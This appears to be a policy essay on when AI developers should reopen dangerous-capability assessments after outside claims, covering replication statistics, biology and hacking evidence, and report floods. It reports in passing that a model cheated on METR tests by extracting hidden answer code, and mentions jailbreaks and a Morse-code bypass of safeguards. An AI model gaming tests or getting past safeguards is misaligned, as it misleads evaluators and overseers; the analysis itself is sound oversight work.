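The condition about a different result is too strict for AI, mainly because the developer has most of the evidence. Someone who objects to a reactor can usually read the application and the regulator's letters to the applicant, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff ordinarily publish both. A biologist who objects to a capability assessment may have only a few pages of a system card. The biologist doesn't know the model's full scores or how much weight the developer gave each test, and can't use the low-refusal version of the model. The biologist might therefore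 have enough evidence to reverse the conclusion but be unable to show that it is enough.

Another difference is that an independent licensing board normally rules on objections to a reactor, while an AI developer rules on objections to its own work. People who object to a reactor also get an earlier chance to do so, under an easier standard. In *Deukmejian v. NRC* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the Commission had wrongly applied its reopening standard to people entitled to a hearing in a separate proceeding. The Commission now accepts that it must give people at least one opportunity to take part before it closes the record. Most outsiders never get that opportunity with a capability assessment.

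A fairer rule would require the claimant to show that the evidence, if true, contradicts a reason the developer gave or probably relied on. The developer would then use its own records to decide whether the conclusion would change, and write down its answer. The developer would have to consider some claims that its unpublished tests already refute, but checking those tests takes far less work than a full reassessment.

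### Two kinds of biology evidence

Biology is harder to judge than cybersecurity because a model can give excellent advice that a novice cannot use. Two studies of models from 2025 seem to conflict, partly because they measured different parts of the problem.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly.

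*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The researchers gave some of their 153 novices access to language models and the others only the internet. Both groups were inexperienced, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale covering skills such as pipetting and cell culture. They attempted harmless tasks that stood in for making a virus. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

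The table compares both studies with OpenAI's High threshold for biology.

| Part | High threshold | Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice | The model alone | Novices |
| Baseline | The tools of 2021 | Expert virologists | Novices with the internet |
| Task | Create a known threat | Answer questions | Complete harmless laboratory tasks |
| Result | Meaningful help that enables success | The model beat the experts | No clear difference in completion |

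The laboratory trial is closer to the threshold's wording, because it measured whether a model's help enables novices to do something. However, the examples in OpenAI's Governance Framework for the matching tier are closer to the written test. They include information similar to what an expert would provide, and help that leads to "accurate and successful troubleshooting". The threshold's definition should take priority over the examples. But a developer that has used written tests to place its own model below High can't fairly reject an outsider's evidence on the grounds that it comes from a written test.

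No novice took part in the virology test, so it doesn't settle whether a model is High. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) partly fills this gap by comparing novices with and without language models on computer-based biology tasks, including questions from the virology test. Access to a model multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The largest gain was on a coding task, where their average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long-form virology questions, though, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, which the researchers considered statistically similar.

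Novices can get useful answers from a model, at least for work done on a screen, but in the lab they may still contaminate a culture or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

The laboratory trial doesn't settle it either, because so few people finished (about four with models and five without, calculated from the percentages). If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a standard statistical test on a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence against a large effect.

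In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the different tasks. They estimated that models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

Small gains can also compound over a long procedure. If a model made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent steps, the novice would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely to complete all three. Using the low end of the range instead gives 0.4, and using the high end gives 18. Real steps aren't independent, and the trial's completion rates show no sign of such a gain, but nine successes in total are too few to rule it out.

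The conclusions these studies could change depend on the developer's reasoning. If a developer had ruled out High because its model was poor at virology troubleshooting, an independent result showing the model beating experts would refute that argument. If it had relied on a laboratory trial in which novices gained nothing, the same result would be a reason for concern but wouldn't contradict the trial. If it already treated the model as High as a precaution, the trial by Hong and colleagues would be too imprecise to justify removing the safeguards.

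Newer models make the virology test less useful and the laboratory result less reassuring. A good score remains relevant for later models that are at least as capable, but once most models outscore the experts, a developer can no longer use the test to rule anything out. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but that result applies only to the models participants used in mid-2025. A better model might explain a failed experiment more clearly or spot a mistake in a photograph. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, so a developer that wants to clear one of them on this basis needs a new trial.

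### Claims that fit no threshold

Some worrying claims don't match any threshold. Suppose a researcher shows that a model changes voters' minds more effectively than professional campaigners do. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so it has no persuasion assessment under that framework to reopen. It lists harmful manipulation in its Governance Framework, but calls its approach exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

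Other claims fall between two levels. For example, a model might let a trained virologist make a known pathogen in a week instead of a year. The virologist is too skilled to count as a novice under High, and the pathogen isn't new enough for Critical, even though the model might have made an attack much easier.

In cases like these, the developer should ask whether its framework needs to change. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track closely. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and the capability must have a plausible way of causing severe harm. The harm itself must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with existing tools such as those of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The persuasion researcher could use these criteria to argue that OpenAI should track persuasion again, but might struggle to show that the harm is immediate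 or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI also lists Research Categories, which are capabilities that don't yet meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It reviews the evidence on them periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether to recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI's listed response to one of them, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, is to start tracking it fully. A convincing demonstration of this ability would therefore clearly fall within the review, although OpenAI sets no deadline for that review.

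Revising a framework can take months, and people may be using the model in the meantime. The developer can add protections before it agrees on a new threshold. OpenAI allows for this with nuclear and radiological weapons, for which its Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold. If a model could meaningfully help someone build such a weapon, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

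## Reproducing the claimed result

If a claim is credible and would change the developer's conclusion, the developer should try to reproduce the result. Success confirms that the claimant's method can work. Failure is much weaker evidence unless the developer copied the claimant's set-up, made enough attempts and used a version of the model that rarely refuses. A developer that neglects any of these can truthfully report that it failed to reproduce a result, even though the result is real.

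### Copy the claimant, then try harder

The first rerun should match the original as closely as possible. The developer needs to know:

- which version of the model the claimant used
- the settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is
- the tools, including any access to the web
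- the budget, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write
- the number of attempts, and what counted as a success

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that models can be surprisingly sensitive to slight changes in a prompt, and that temperature can also affect results. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make every attempt identical, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), so checking a claimed result requires several attempts even when the set-up is copied exactly.

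The token budget alone can determine the outcome of a test. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of them on every attempt. When the testers removed the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

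A rerun can also be too easy for the model if the biologist has published the transcripts. With web access, it can find them and copy the answer, so the developer has to block those pages.

Conversations are harder to reproduce than single questions. If the developer resends a student's messages word for word, the model may answer the first one differently, and the student's next question will no longer make sense. The developer can instead load the original conversation up to just before the model gave the crucial advice, generate many new replies from there, and ask a virologist to grade them. This might take days and would show how often the model gives good advice, but finding out whether students can follow it would require another laboratory trial.

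After repeating the claimant's test exactly, the developer should try the same prompts on its low-refusal version of the model. The public model may refuse because the developer has since blocked the claimant's jailbreak, and such a refusal is not evidence about the model's ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training hides capabilities that even attackers with few resources can reach through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. If the developer trained the low-refusal version separately, its skills may differ slightly, so it helps to check that both versions do equally well on harmless tasks.

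The developer should then try to get a stronger result than the claimant did, using better prompts, more tools, fine-tuning and longer runs. METR's example framework suggests running agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) until their performance levels off or they cost as much as a skilled human. Extra attempts are no substitute for fine-tuning. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that results from repeated sampling neither predict nor set an upper limit on what a model could do after further training.

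| Run | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on the public model | The method works, and the public can use it | Refusals, a changed set-up or bad luck may be the cause |
| Same prompts on the low-refusal version | The ability is real, even if safeguards normally block it | With enough attempts, this is good evidence against the claimed method |
| Stronger elicitation on the low-refusal version | The standing conclusion may be wrong, even if the claimant's method failed | This is the best support for the standing conclusion, though still only a lower bound |

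A run with stronger elicitation can succeed after the other two runs fail. The claimant would then have been right but had bad evidence, so the developer shouldn't stop investigating just because it couldn't reproduce the original demonstration.

The developer can also learn from giving the task to an older model it has already judged safe. If that model succeeds too, the task probably doesn't demonstrate a dangerous ability, as Anthropic argued about the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5. But the developer may instead have misjudged the older model.

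### How many attempts a failure needs

The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate of each attempt. The run of 50 failures is the case *n* = 50.

For a method that works 8% of the time, ten attempts all fail with a probability of 0.92^10, or about 43%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the developer needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.92 ≈ 35.9,

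which means 36 attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten attempts are enough to test a claim that a method works half the time, but too few to refute a claim that it works only rarely.

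By the same formula, if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a higher rate would produce 100 failures less than 5% of the time. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Claimed rates are uncertain too. Eight successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%, and people are more likely to publish a lucky result than an unlucky one. A cautious developer would plan for the low end, which takes about 85 attempts instead of 36. Often no rate is available. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes work on AI agents for relying too often on a single run and too rarely reporting the number of runs. Without a rate, the developer can start from the threshold and ask how low a success rate would still be dangerous.

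A failed rerun has a likelihood ratio, like the answers to the earlier questions about credibility. If the claimed method works 8% of the time, ten attempts have a 43% chance of all failing, compared with 100% if it never works. The ratio is therefore 0.43, which lowers a claim's probability from 50% to 30%. Thirty-six failures would lower it from 50% to about 5%.

Failed attempts to reproduce a result are much weaker evidence against it when the model refuses most of them. Suppose the public model's safeguards block nine attempts in ten, regardless of its ability. The expected success rate falls from 8% to 0.8%, so ten failures are 92% likely even if the claim is true, and they lower the claim's probability only from 50% to 48%. The developer should record why each attempt failed, because a refusal is weaker evidence against the claim than a wrong answer.

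More attempts can't make up for a set-up that differs from the claimant's in a way that matters. If the claimant's model could run code and the developer's couldn't, 100 failed attempts are evidence only about the model without that tool.

Recent models still solve many tasks only occasionally. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which each model attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row averaged 18%. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with an average of 47%.

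### o3 and the Linux kernel

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how OpenAI's o3 model found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. His post is unusually useful for planning a rerun because he counted the model's failures.

Heelan began with a vulnerability he had already found. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. The model found the vulnerability in 8 runs and reported no vulnerability in 66. It also produced 28 false alarms. These counts total 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.

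Heelan ran the same test on two older models from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. He concluded that o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but the gap between o3's 8 successes and Sonnet 3.7's 3 could easily be luck. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this unlikely would appear about 21% of the time if both models had the same true success rate. For the gap of 8 to 0 between o3 and Sonnet 3.5, the figure is less than 1%.

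Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code. In another 100 runs, the model found the known flaw once. While reading the other outputs, he found that one correctly reported a similar flaw he hadn't known about.

If OpenAI had run the easier test ten times, it would have had a 43% chance of finding nothing, based on the success rate in Heelan's 100 runs. On the harder test, assuming a true success rate of 1%, ten runs would have missed the known flaw about 90% of the time, and 100 runs would have missed it 37% of the time. Heelan mentions only one report of the new flaw, so a short rerun would probably have missed that too. OpenAI could then have said in good faith that it couldn't reproduce the discovery, even though the vulnerability was real.

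OpenAI already uses a minimum success rate in its Safety Bug Bounty. If someone reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's AI agent, the behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Applied to capability claims, that threshold would have excluded everything in Heelan's post, though it may be a sensible way to decide which product flaws deserve a reward.

Heelan also published his prompts and code, which would have made a rerun fairly easy. But he warned that others might not get identical results. He had deleted the file of code for o3 to analyse, and hadn't repeated the experiment with the copy he later regenerated.

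### What the human contributed

Heelan estimated about one useful result for every 50 useless ones. Somebody had to read the false alarms and recognise the real flaw among them. If an expert needs half an hour to check each report, 50 reports take 25 hours, and a novice might never find the right one.

Before o3 started, he also chose the code, explained what the software did and told the model what kind of flaw to look for. His experiment is therefore good evidence that an expert with o3 can find a flaw the expert would otherwise have missed, but weak evidence that o3 could do the whole job alone or help a beginner do it.

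The amount of code a person selects can change the result. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, tested whether other models could find flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. When GPT-5.4 received the whole file containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, it missed the flaw entirely in six of eight tests. When the testers supplied only the relevant function, a short section of the file, GPT-5.4 and two other leading models all identified the flaw. Semgrep has a commercial interest in showing that finding flaws takes more than a good model, but its result fits Heelan's, in which o3 also did worse with more code.

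The developer should include the sorting in a rerun to find out what the model contributes. They can give all the outputs to someone who doesn't know the answer, then record how long that person takes and whether they pick out the real flaw. If the model reports the flaw in 8% of runs and the person recognises it only half the time, together they succeed in 4% of runs, and the developer needs 74 runs rather than 36. Heelan wasn't sure he would have read every report carefully enough to spot o3's best ideas.

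False alarms matter less if a computer can reject them. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, so a model that can write exploits can check many of its own reports. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests that this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models.

Models have become much better since o3 at turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. If "several hundred" means 300, a ten-run check of Opus 4.6 would have produced no working exploits 94% of the time. A developer that dismissed the two successes as flukes would have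 been right that Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded, but would have had no warning of what the next model could do.

Progress in finding flaws is harder to measure. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding them and that the many recent discoveries may partly reflect higher spending. Mythos Preview's results for curl, a heavily audited piece of software, contained one real, low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools. A developer also cannot measure progress simply by giving Heelan's test to a new model, because the model may have learned the answer from his post during training.

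### Two versions with the same name

Mythos Preview also shows why the exact version matters. AISI tested two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its development. Both attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

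Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show that the later one was twice as good. If the checkpoints were equally good, the earlier one would still get three or fewer of the nine successes in these 20 runs about 18.5% of the time (31,060 in 167,960). Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this to 37% (Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

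The later checkpoint was probably stronger. It also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. But if a claimant reports 6 successes in 10 runs and the developer gets 3 in 10, the developer has no good reason to call the claim exaggerated.

Recording partial progress gets more information out of each run, including failed ones. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. A developer that reran the test with a tenth of those tokens would make it much harder to pass.

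Epoch AI found that confusion between versions had misled outside observers. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. That was nearly true of the early version, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A developer that tests a claim about one version on another may wrongly reject the claim.

### One model, three scores

Two people can also disagree after watching the same model do the same things. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three results:

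| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

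How to score cheating depends on the claim. If somebody claims that a model can do a month of software engineering, a stolen answer is no evidence for it. If the claim is about hacking, breaking into the part of the system that holds the answer may be the skill in question. The developer therefore has to read the transcripts as well as count the passes.

The number of attempts behind each score matters too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports some of its network attack tests as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 8% of single attempts would pass such a test 74% of the time. A developer that compared its own single-attempt score with a claimant's best-of-16 score would wrongly conclude that the claimed result had failed to reproduce.

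The developer and the claimant should agree on the scoring and the number of attempts before the rerun starts. Otherwise, either can choose whichever figure favours them afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against the same mistake on a smaller scale, when a tester selects the best run after seeing the results.

### Should replication come before reopening?

A developer could refuse to reopen an assessment until somebody has reproduced the outside result. This would filter out many mistakes, including lucky successes, mixed-up model versions and faulty scoring. It would also keep the developer from spending weeks on a full reassessment because of an error that a few days of testing could reveal.

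The main objection is that this rule favours whoever controls the model. The biologist can't test the low-refusal version and may lose access to the original one when the developer updates its product. The developer chooses the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and it has a commercial reason to hope the attempts fail. Even acting in good faith, it may fail to reproduce the result if it makes only ten attempts on the public model.

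Even professional evaluators depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, along with its unedited reasoning, but METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement and get OpenAI's approval for its report. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

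Requiring replication also delays action most for the claims that are hardest to test. A software exploit may take an afternoon to rerun, while a laboratory trial with novices could take months. Some evidence, such as a real attack in which somebody used the model, can't be safely repeated.

Developers can also fairly complain that a claimant can answer every failed rerun by saying the company did it wrong, which makes the claim impossible to refute. Agreeing on the test design in advance limits this problem. If the biologist accepts beforehand that 36 attempts with certain prompts are a fair test of an 8% success rate, the biologist will find it hard to reject the result later.

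A developer can also share a rerun without handing over the model. For one benchmark of hacking ability, Anthropic ran all its own models and gave every result and transcript to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. A developer could do the same for a claimant, or for an independent expert if the transcripts are too dangerous to share widely. The outsider would still have to trust that the developer ran the version it said it did, but could see whether the model refused, lacked a tool or ran out of budget.

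A middle position is that a developer should need replication to change an assessment's conclusion, but not to start investigating. METR's example framework is similar. Its imaginary developer starts with automated screening and moves to more intensive tests when screening, monitoring or incident reports show "potential concerns", even if nobody has confirmed them.

Whether the rerun comes before or after the decision to reopen the assessment should depend on how long it takes. If it takes days, the developer can do it first, as a light-touch check. The developer should begin without waiting for a second outsider to confirm the claim, since it has better access to the model than any outsider does. If the rerun would take months, as a laboratory trial might, the developer should reopen the assessment based on the original evidence and make the replication part of the reassessment, because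 waiting would leave the existing conclusion in place the whole time.

The requirement should also cover both confirming and refuting a result. One unrepeated trial shouldn't be enough to establish that a model can help novices make a weapon, and ten failed attempts to repeat the trial shouldn't be enough to refute it. A precautionary finding, like OpenAI's about ChatGPT agent, needs less evidence. A credible but unrepeated result can remove a developer's grounds for ruling out a capability, even though it doesn't prove that the model has it.

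## Setting the bar: the costs of reacting too often and too rarely

A developer should reopen a capability assessment when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of the work. Let *p* be the probability that the standing conclusion is wrong, *H* the harm the developer would avoid by finding out now, and *C* the cost of a full reassessment. If the developer reassesses, it pays *C* whatever it finds. If it doesn't, it expects to lose *pH*. So it should reopen when

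*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a reassessment costs 50 units and an uncorrected mistake costs 500, reassessing is worthwhile once the probability of a mistake exceeds 10%. If the mistake costs 5,000, the bar falls to 1%. The claimant does not have to show that the developer is probably wrong in either case.

*H* covers only the harm between now and the day the developer would have found the mistake anyway. If a scheduled reassessment begins in two weeks, it may make sense to wait for it. *H* is also close to zero for a model like ChatGPT agent, which already has the safeguards the developer would add if the evidence proved correct. The rule assumes that a reassessment always finds the mistake. If reassessments find only half of all mistakes, *p* has to be twice as high to justify one.

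Likelihood ratios connect this rule to the evidence. Suppose 2% of the claims a developer receives are correct and important enough to overturn a conclusion. A new claim then starts with odds of 1 to 49. Evidence with a ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. A ratio of 1.5, which might describe a cropped screenshot, raises the probability only to about 3%. With a bar of 10%, only the stronger evidence justifies a full reassessment.

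### An example with 200 claims

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer receives 200 claims a year, of which 4 are true. A full reassessment costs 50 units, a light-touch check costs 1, and missing a true claim costs 500. The check catches 80% of true claims and wrongly flags 10% of false ones.

On average, the check flags 3.2 of the 4 true claims and 19.6 of the 196 false ones, so the developer carries out 22.8 full reassessments.

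| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of reassessments | True claims missed | Total if a miss costs 500 | Total if a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess everything | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Check first | 200 | 1,140 | 0.8 | 1,740 | 5,340 |

Checking first is the cheapest policy in both cases, but when a miss costs 500 units, it is only slightly cheaper than dismissing every report. When a miss costs ten times as much, dismissing every report becomes the most expensive policy. The cost of checking first also triples, entirely because of the 0.8 true claims that the check misses. With these numbers, checking first is cheapest as long as a miss costs between about 420 and 10,800 units. Below that range, it is cheapest to dismiss every report, and above it, to reassess after every claim.

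The check should also be more sensitive when a miss costs more. Suppose a more sensitive check catches 95% of true claims but flags 30% of false ones. If a miss costs 500, the total cost rises from 1,740 to 3,430 because of the extra false alarms. If a miss costs 5,000, the total falls from 5,340 to 4,330. A developer should therefore tolerate more false alarms about biological weapons than about a capability that could do less damage.

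### The inputs nobody knows

A developer can work out the costs of checks and reassessments from its own records. It can also learn how often the check raises false alarms, because it investigates every claim the check flags. The number of true claims the check misses is much harder to find out, because nobody looks further into the claims it doesn't flag.

A developer could test its reviewers by writing up capabilities it already knows about as outside reports and seeing how many the reviewers catch. Investigating a random sample of rejected claims wouldn't help much, because so few are true. In the example, the developer rejects about 177 claims a year, and on average fewer than one is true, so a sample of ten would have less than a 5% chance of including a true one.

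The cost of a miss is the most uncertain number. Suppose one unit is a day of an expert's work, worth $2,000. If a miss carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster, its expected cost is $1 million, or 500 units. If the chance is one in 100, the expected cost is 5,000 units. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a particular model, yet the bar for a full reassessment is ten times higher at one in 1,000 than at one in 100.

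The starting probability is also uncertain, and it should depend on how close the model was to the threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that confidently ruling out that the model had reached one of its AI research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A credible claim that Anthropic had misjudged that model should start with a much higher probability than a similar claim about a model that had failed every relevant test by a wide margin.

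### The cost of reacting too often

Assessing a model more often can make each assessment worse. Anthropic says that finishing one round of tests three days late let its teams refine their elicitation and produced better evaluations, and it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The company was justifying a decision to relax its own rule, and its example concerns scheduled tests rather than outside claims. Still, staff who have to drop their other work for each new claim will plausibly elicit less from the model and miss more.

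A reaction can also be far more disruptive than the reassessment. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after Amazon's report, everyone lost access to the model because of an exploit that, by Anthropic's account, much weaker models could also produce. Even a claim that doesn't lead to a suspension can take up a lot of time. Akamai, a cloud and security company, notes that when people publish unverified vulnerabilities without contacting the vendor, that company's press office may have to rush out statements while its engineers hurry to investigate.

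The curl project has unusually good records of what happens when outside claims arrive too quickly. Volunteers and paid maintainers look after curl, a free data-transfer program used in a vast number of other products, and the project had paid rewards for reports of security flaws since 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project was receiving about two submissions a week that year. About 20% were what he called AI slop, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities.

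In January 2026 the project received seven reports in sixteen hours. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that none of the twenty reports so far that year had identified a vulnerability, although some had found ordinary bugs. He announced that month that he would end the rewards, and the programme closed on 1 February. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), he wrote that the poor reports took "a serious mental toll" and were sometimes time-consuming to debunk.

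The reports then improved. In March the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, without offering rewards. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April it was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but he also thought the AI tools had improved. In either case, a developer that had set its starting probability from January's results would have been badly wrong by April.

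Better reports didn't reduce the workload. Assessing each one takes hours to days, and good reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers who pay for support, to give its team a rest, according to OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*. Over one weekend in October and the days after it, the team received about ten new reports a day, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email (2026).

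Many of these reports are correct but unimportant. On 5 November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. An AI developer could face the same problem if people use AI to produce hundreds of accurate transcripts of models doing impressive things that don't bear on any capability threshold. The developer would then save more time by asking early whether a claim would change the assessment's conclusion than by trying to prove the claim false.

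curl is a small project, and frontier developers can hire more reviewers. But they may not escape the flood. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for clients including OpenAI, received more than four times as many submissions over three weeks in March 2026, most of them wrong or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

### Deliberate flooding

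Somebody could also send false claims on purpose. A rival might want to occupy a developer's safety staff before a launch, or an attacker who has found a dangerous ability might want to hide an honest report of it among false ones. Stenberg has compared curl's flood of reports to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overloads a website with requests, but he notes that many of the senders really think they have found something. If well-meaning people can overwhelm a team, a hostile group probably could too.

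In the example, each false claim costs the developer an average of 6 units: 1 for the check, plus a one-in-ten chance of a 50-unit reassessment. An attacker who sends 1,800 fake claims therefore adds 10,800 units to the cost of checking first. If a miss costs 500 units, the total rises from 1,740 to 12,540, while dismissing every report still costs 2,000. The developer then has a strong reason to stop reading reports, which may be what the attacker wants. If a miss costs 5,000 units, checking still costs less than dismissing, at 16,140 against 20,000.

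Limits on each sender help a little. In October, curl began limiting each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. But an attacker can create more accounts, so making fake evidence easy to detect is better. If a developer can automatically compare claimed sessions with its own records and reject 95% of the fakes with almost no effort, the flood adds 540 units instead of 10,800. It should not apply this check to claims about open-weight models, because people can run those on their own computers and the developer will have no record of the session.

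### The cost of dismissing a true claim

While a developer leaves a wrong assessment in place, anyone who learns of the ability it missed can use it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system's release. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users wrote in Morse code. That is mainly a safeguard failure, but an ability that the developer's tests missed could also go unnoticed until after release.

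The developer's own tests may take too long to reveal the mistake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google's framework a score of only 10% for how often it requires evaluations, partly because a new assessment depends on noticing a jump in capability. By the time the developer notices the jump, it may be too large for the existing safeguards to handle. An outside report can reveal the problem earlier, but it helps only if somebody acts on it.

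Dismissal also makes people less likely to report privately next time. A researcher who gets no answer can post the evidence publicly, where attackers can read it. Barton-Cooper, who received only an automated reply from xAI, later described his report in an article but left out the dangerous details. Other researchers may be less careful, or may conclude from his experience that writing to the company is pointless.

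A company that has wrongly dismissed claims will also find it harder to reassure people when a claim is false. OpenAI already has this problem to some extent. California sued the company in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that it had lost control of its models in 80 incidents and put growth ahead of safety. The allegations concern OpenAI's control of its models rather than rejected capability claims, but people who believe them are unlikely to accept a one-line statement that OpenAI has looked into the biologist's transcripts.

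A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall open weights that other people have downloaded. If it learns after an open release that its assessment was wrong, it can still warn the authorities and hold back the next model, but it can't add safeguards to the copies already in use. Finding the mistake therefore prevents the most harm just before the release. The developer should check a claim that arrives the week before, even if the claim is quite weak, because a delay of a few days does little harm by comparison.

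### Four steps and their bars

A developer can respond to outside evidence in stages. It can start with a brief check, add a temporary precaution, carry out a full reassessment and, at the end, change its conclusion. Steps that take less effort should require less evidence.

In the 200-claim example, checking a false claim costs an average of 6 units. If a miss costs 500 units, checking a true claim saves an average of 359, which is an 80% chance of saving 450, minus 1 for the check itself. If *p* is the probability that a claim is true, the check is worth running when *p* × 359 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 6, or when *p* is above 1.6%.

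The same method shows when to skip the check. Once a claim is likely enough to be true, the risk that the check wrongly dismisses it outweighs the money saved on false alarms. The threshold is a probability of about 33% if a miss costs 500 and 4.3% if it costs 5,000.

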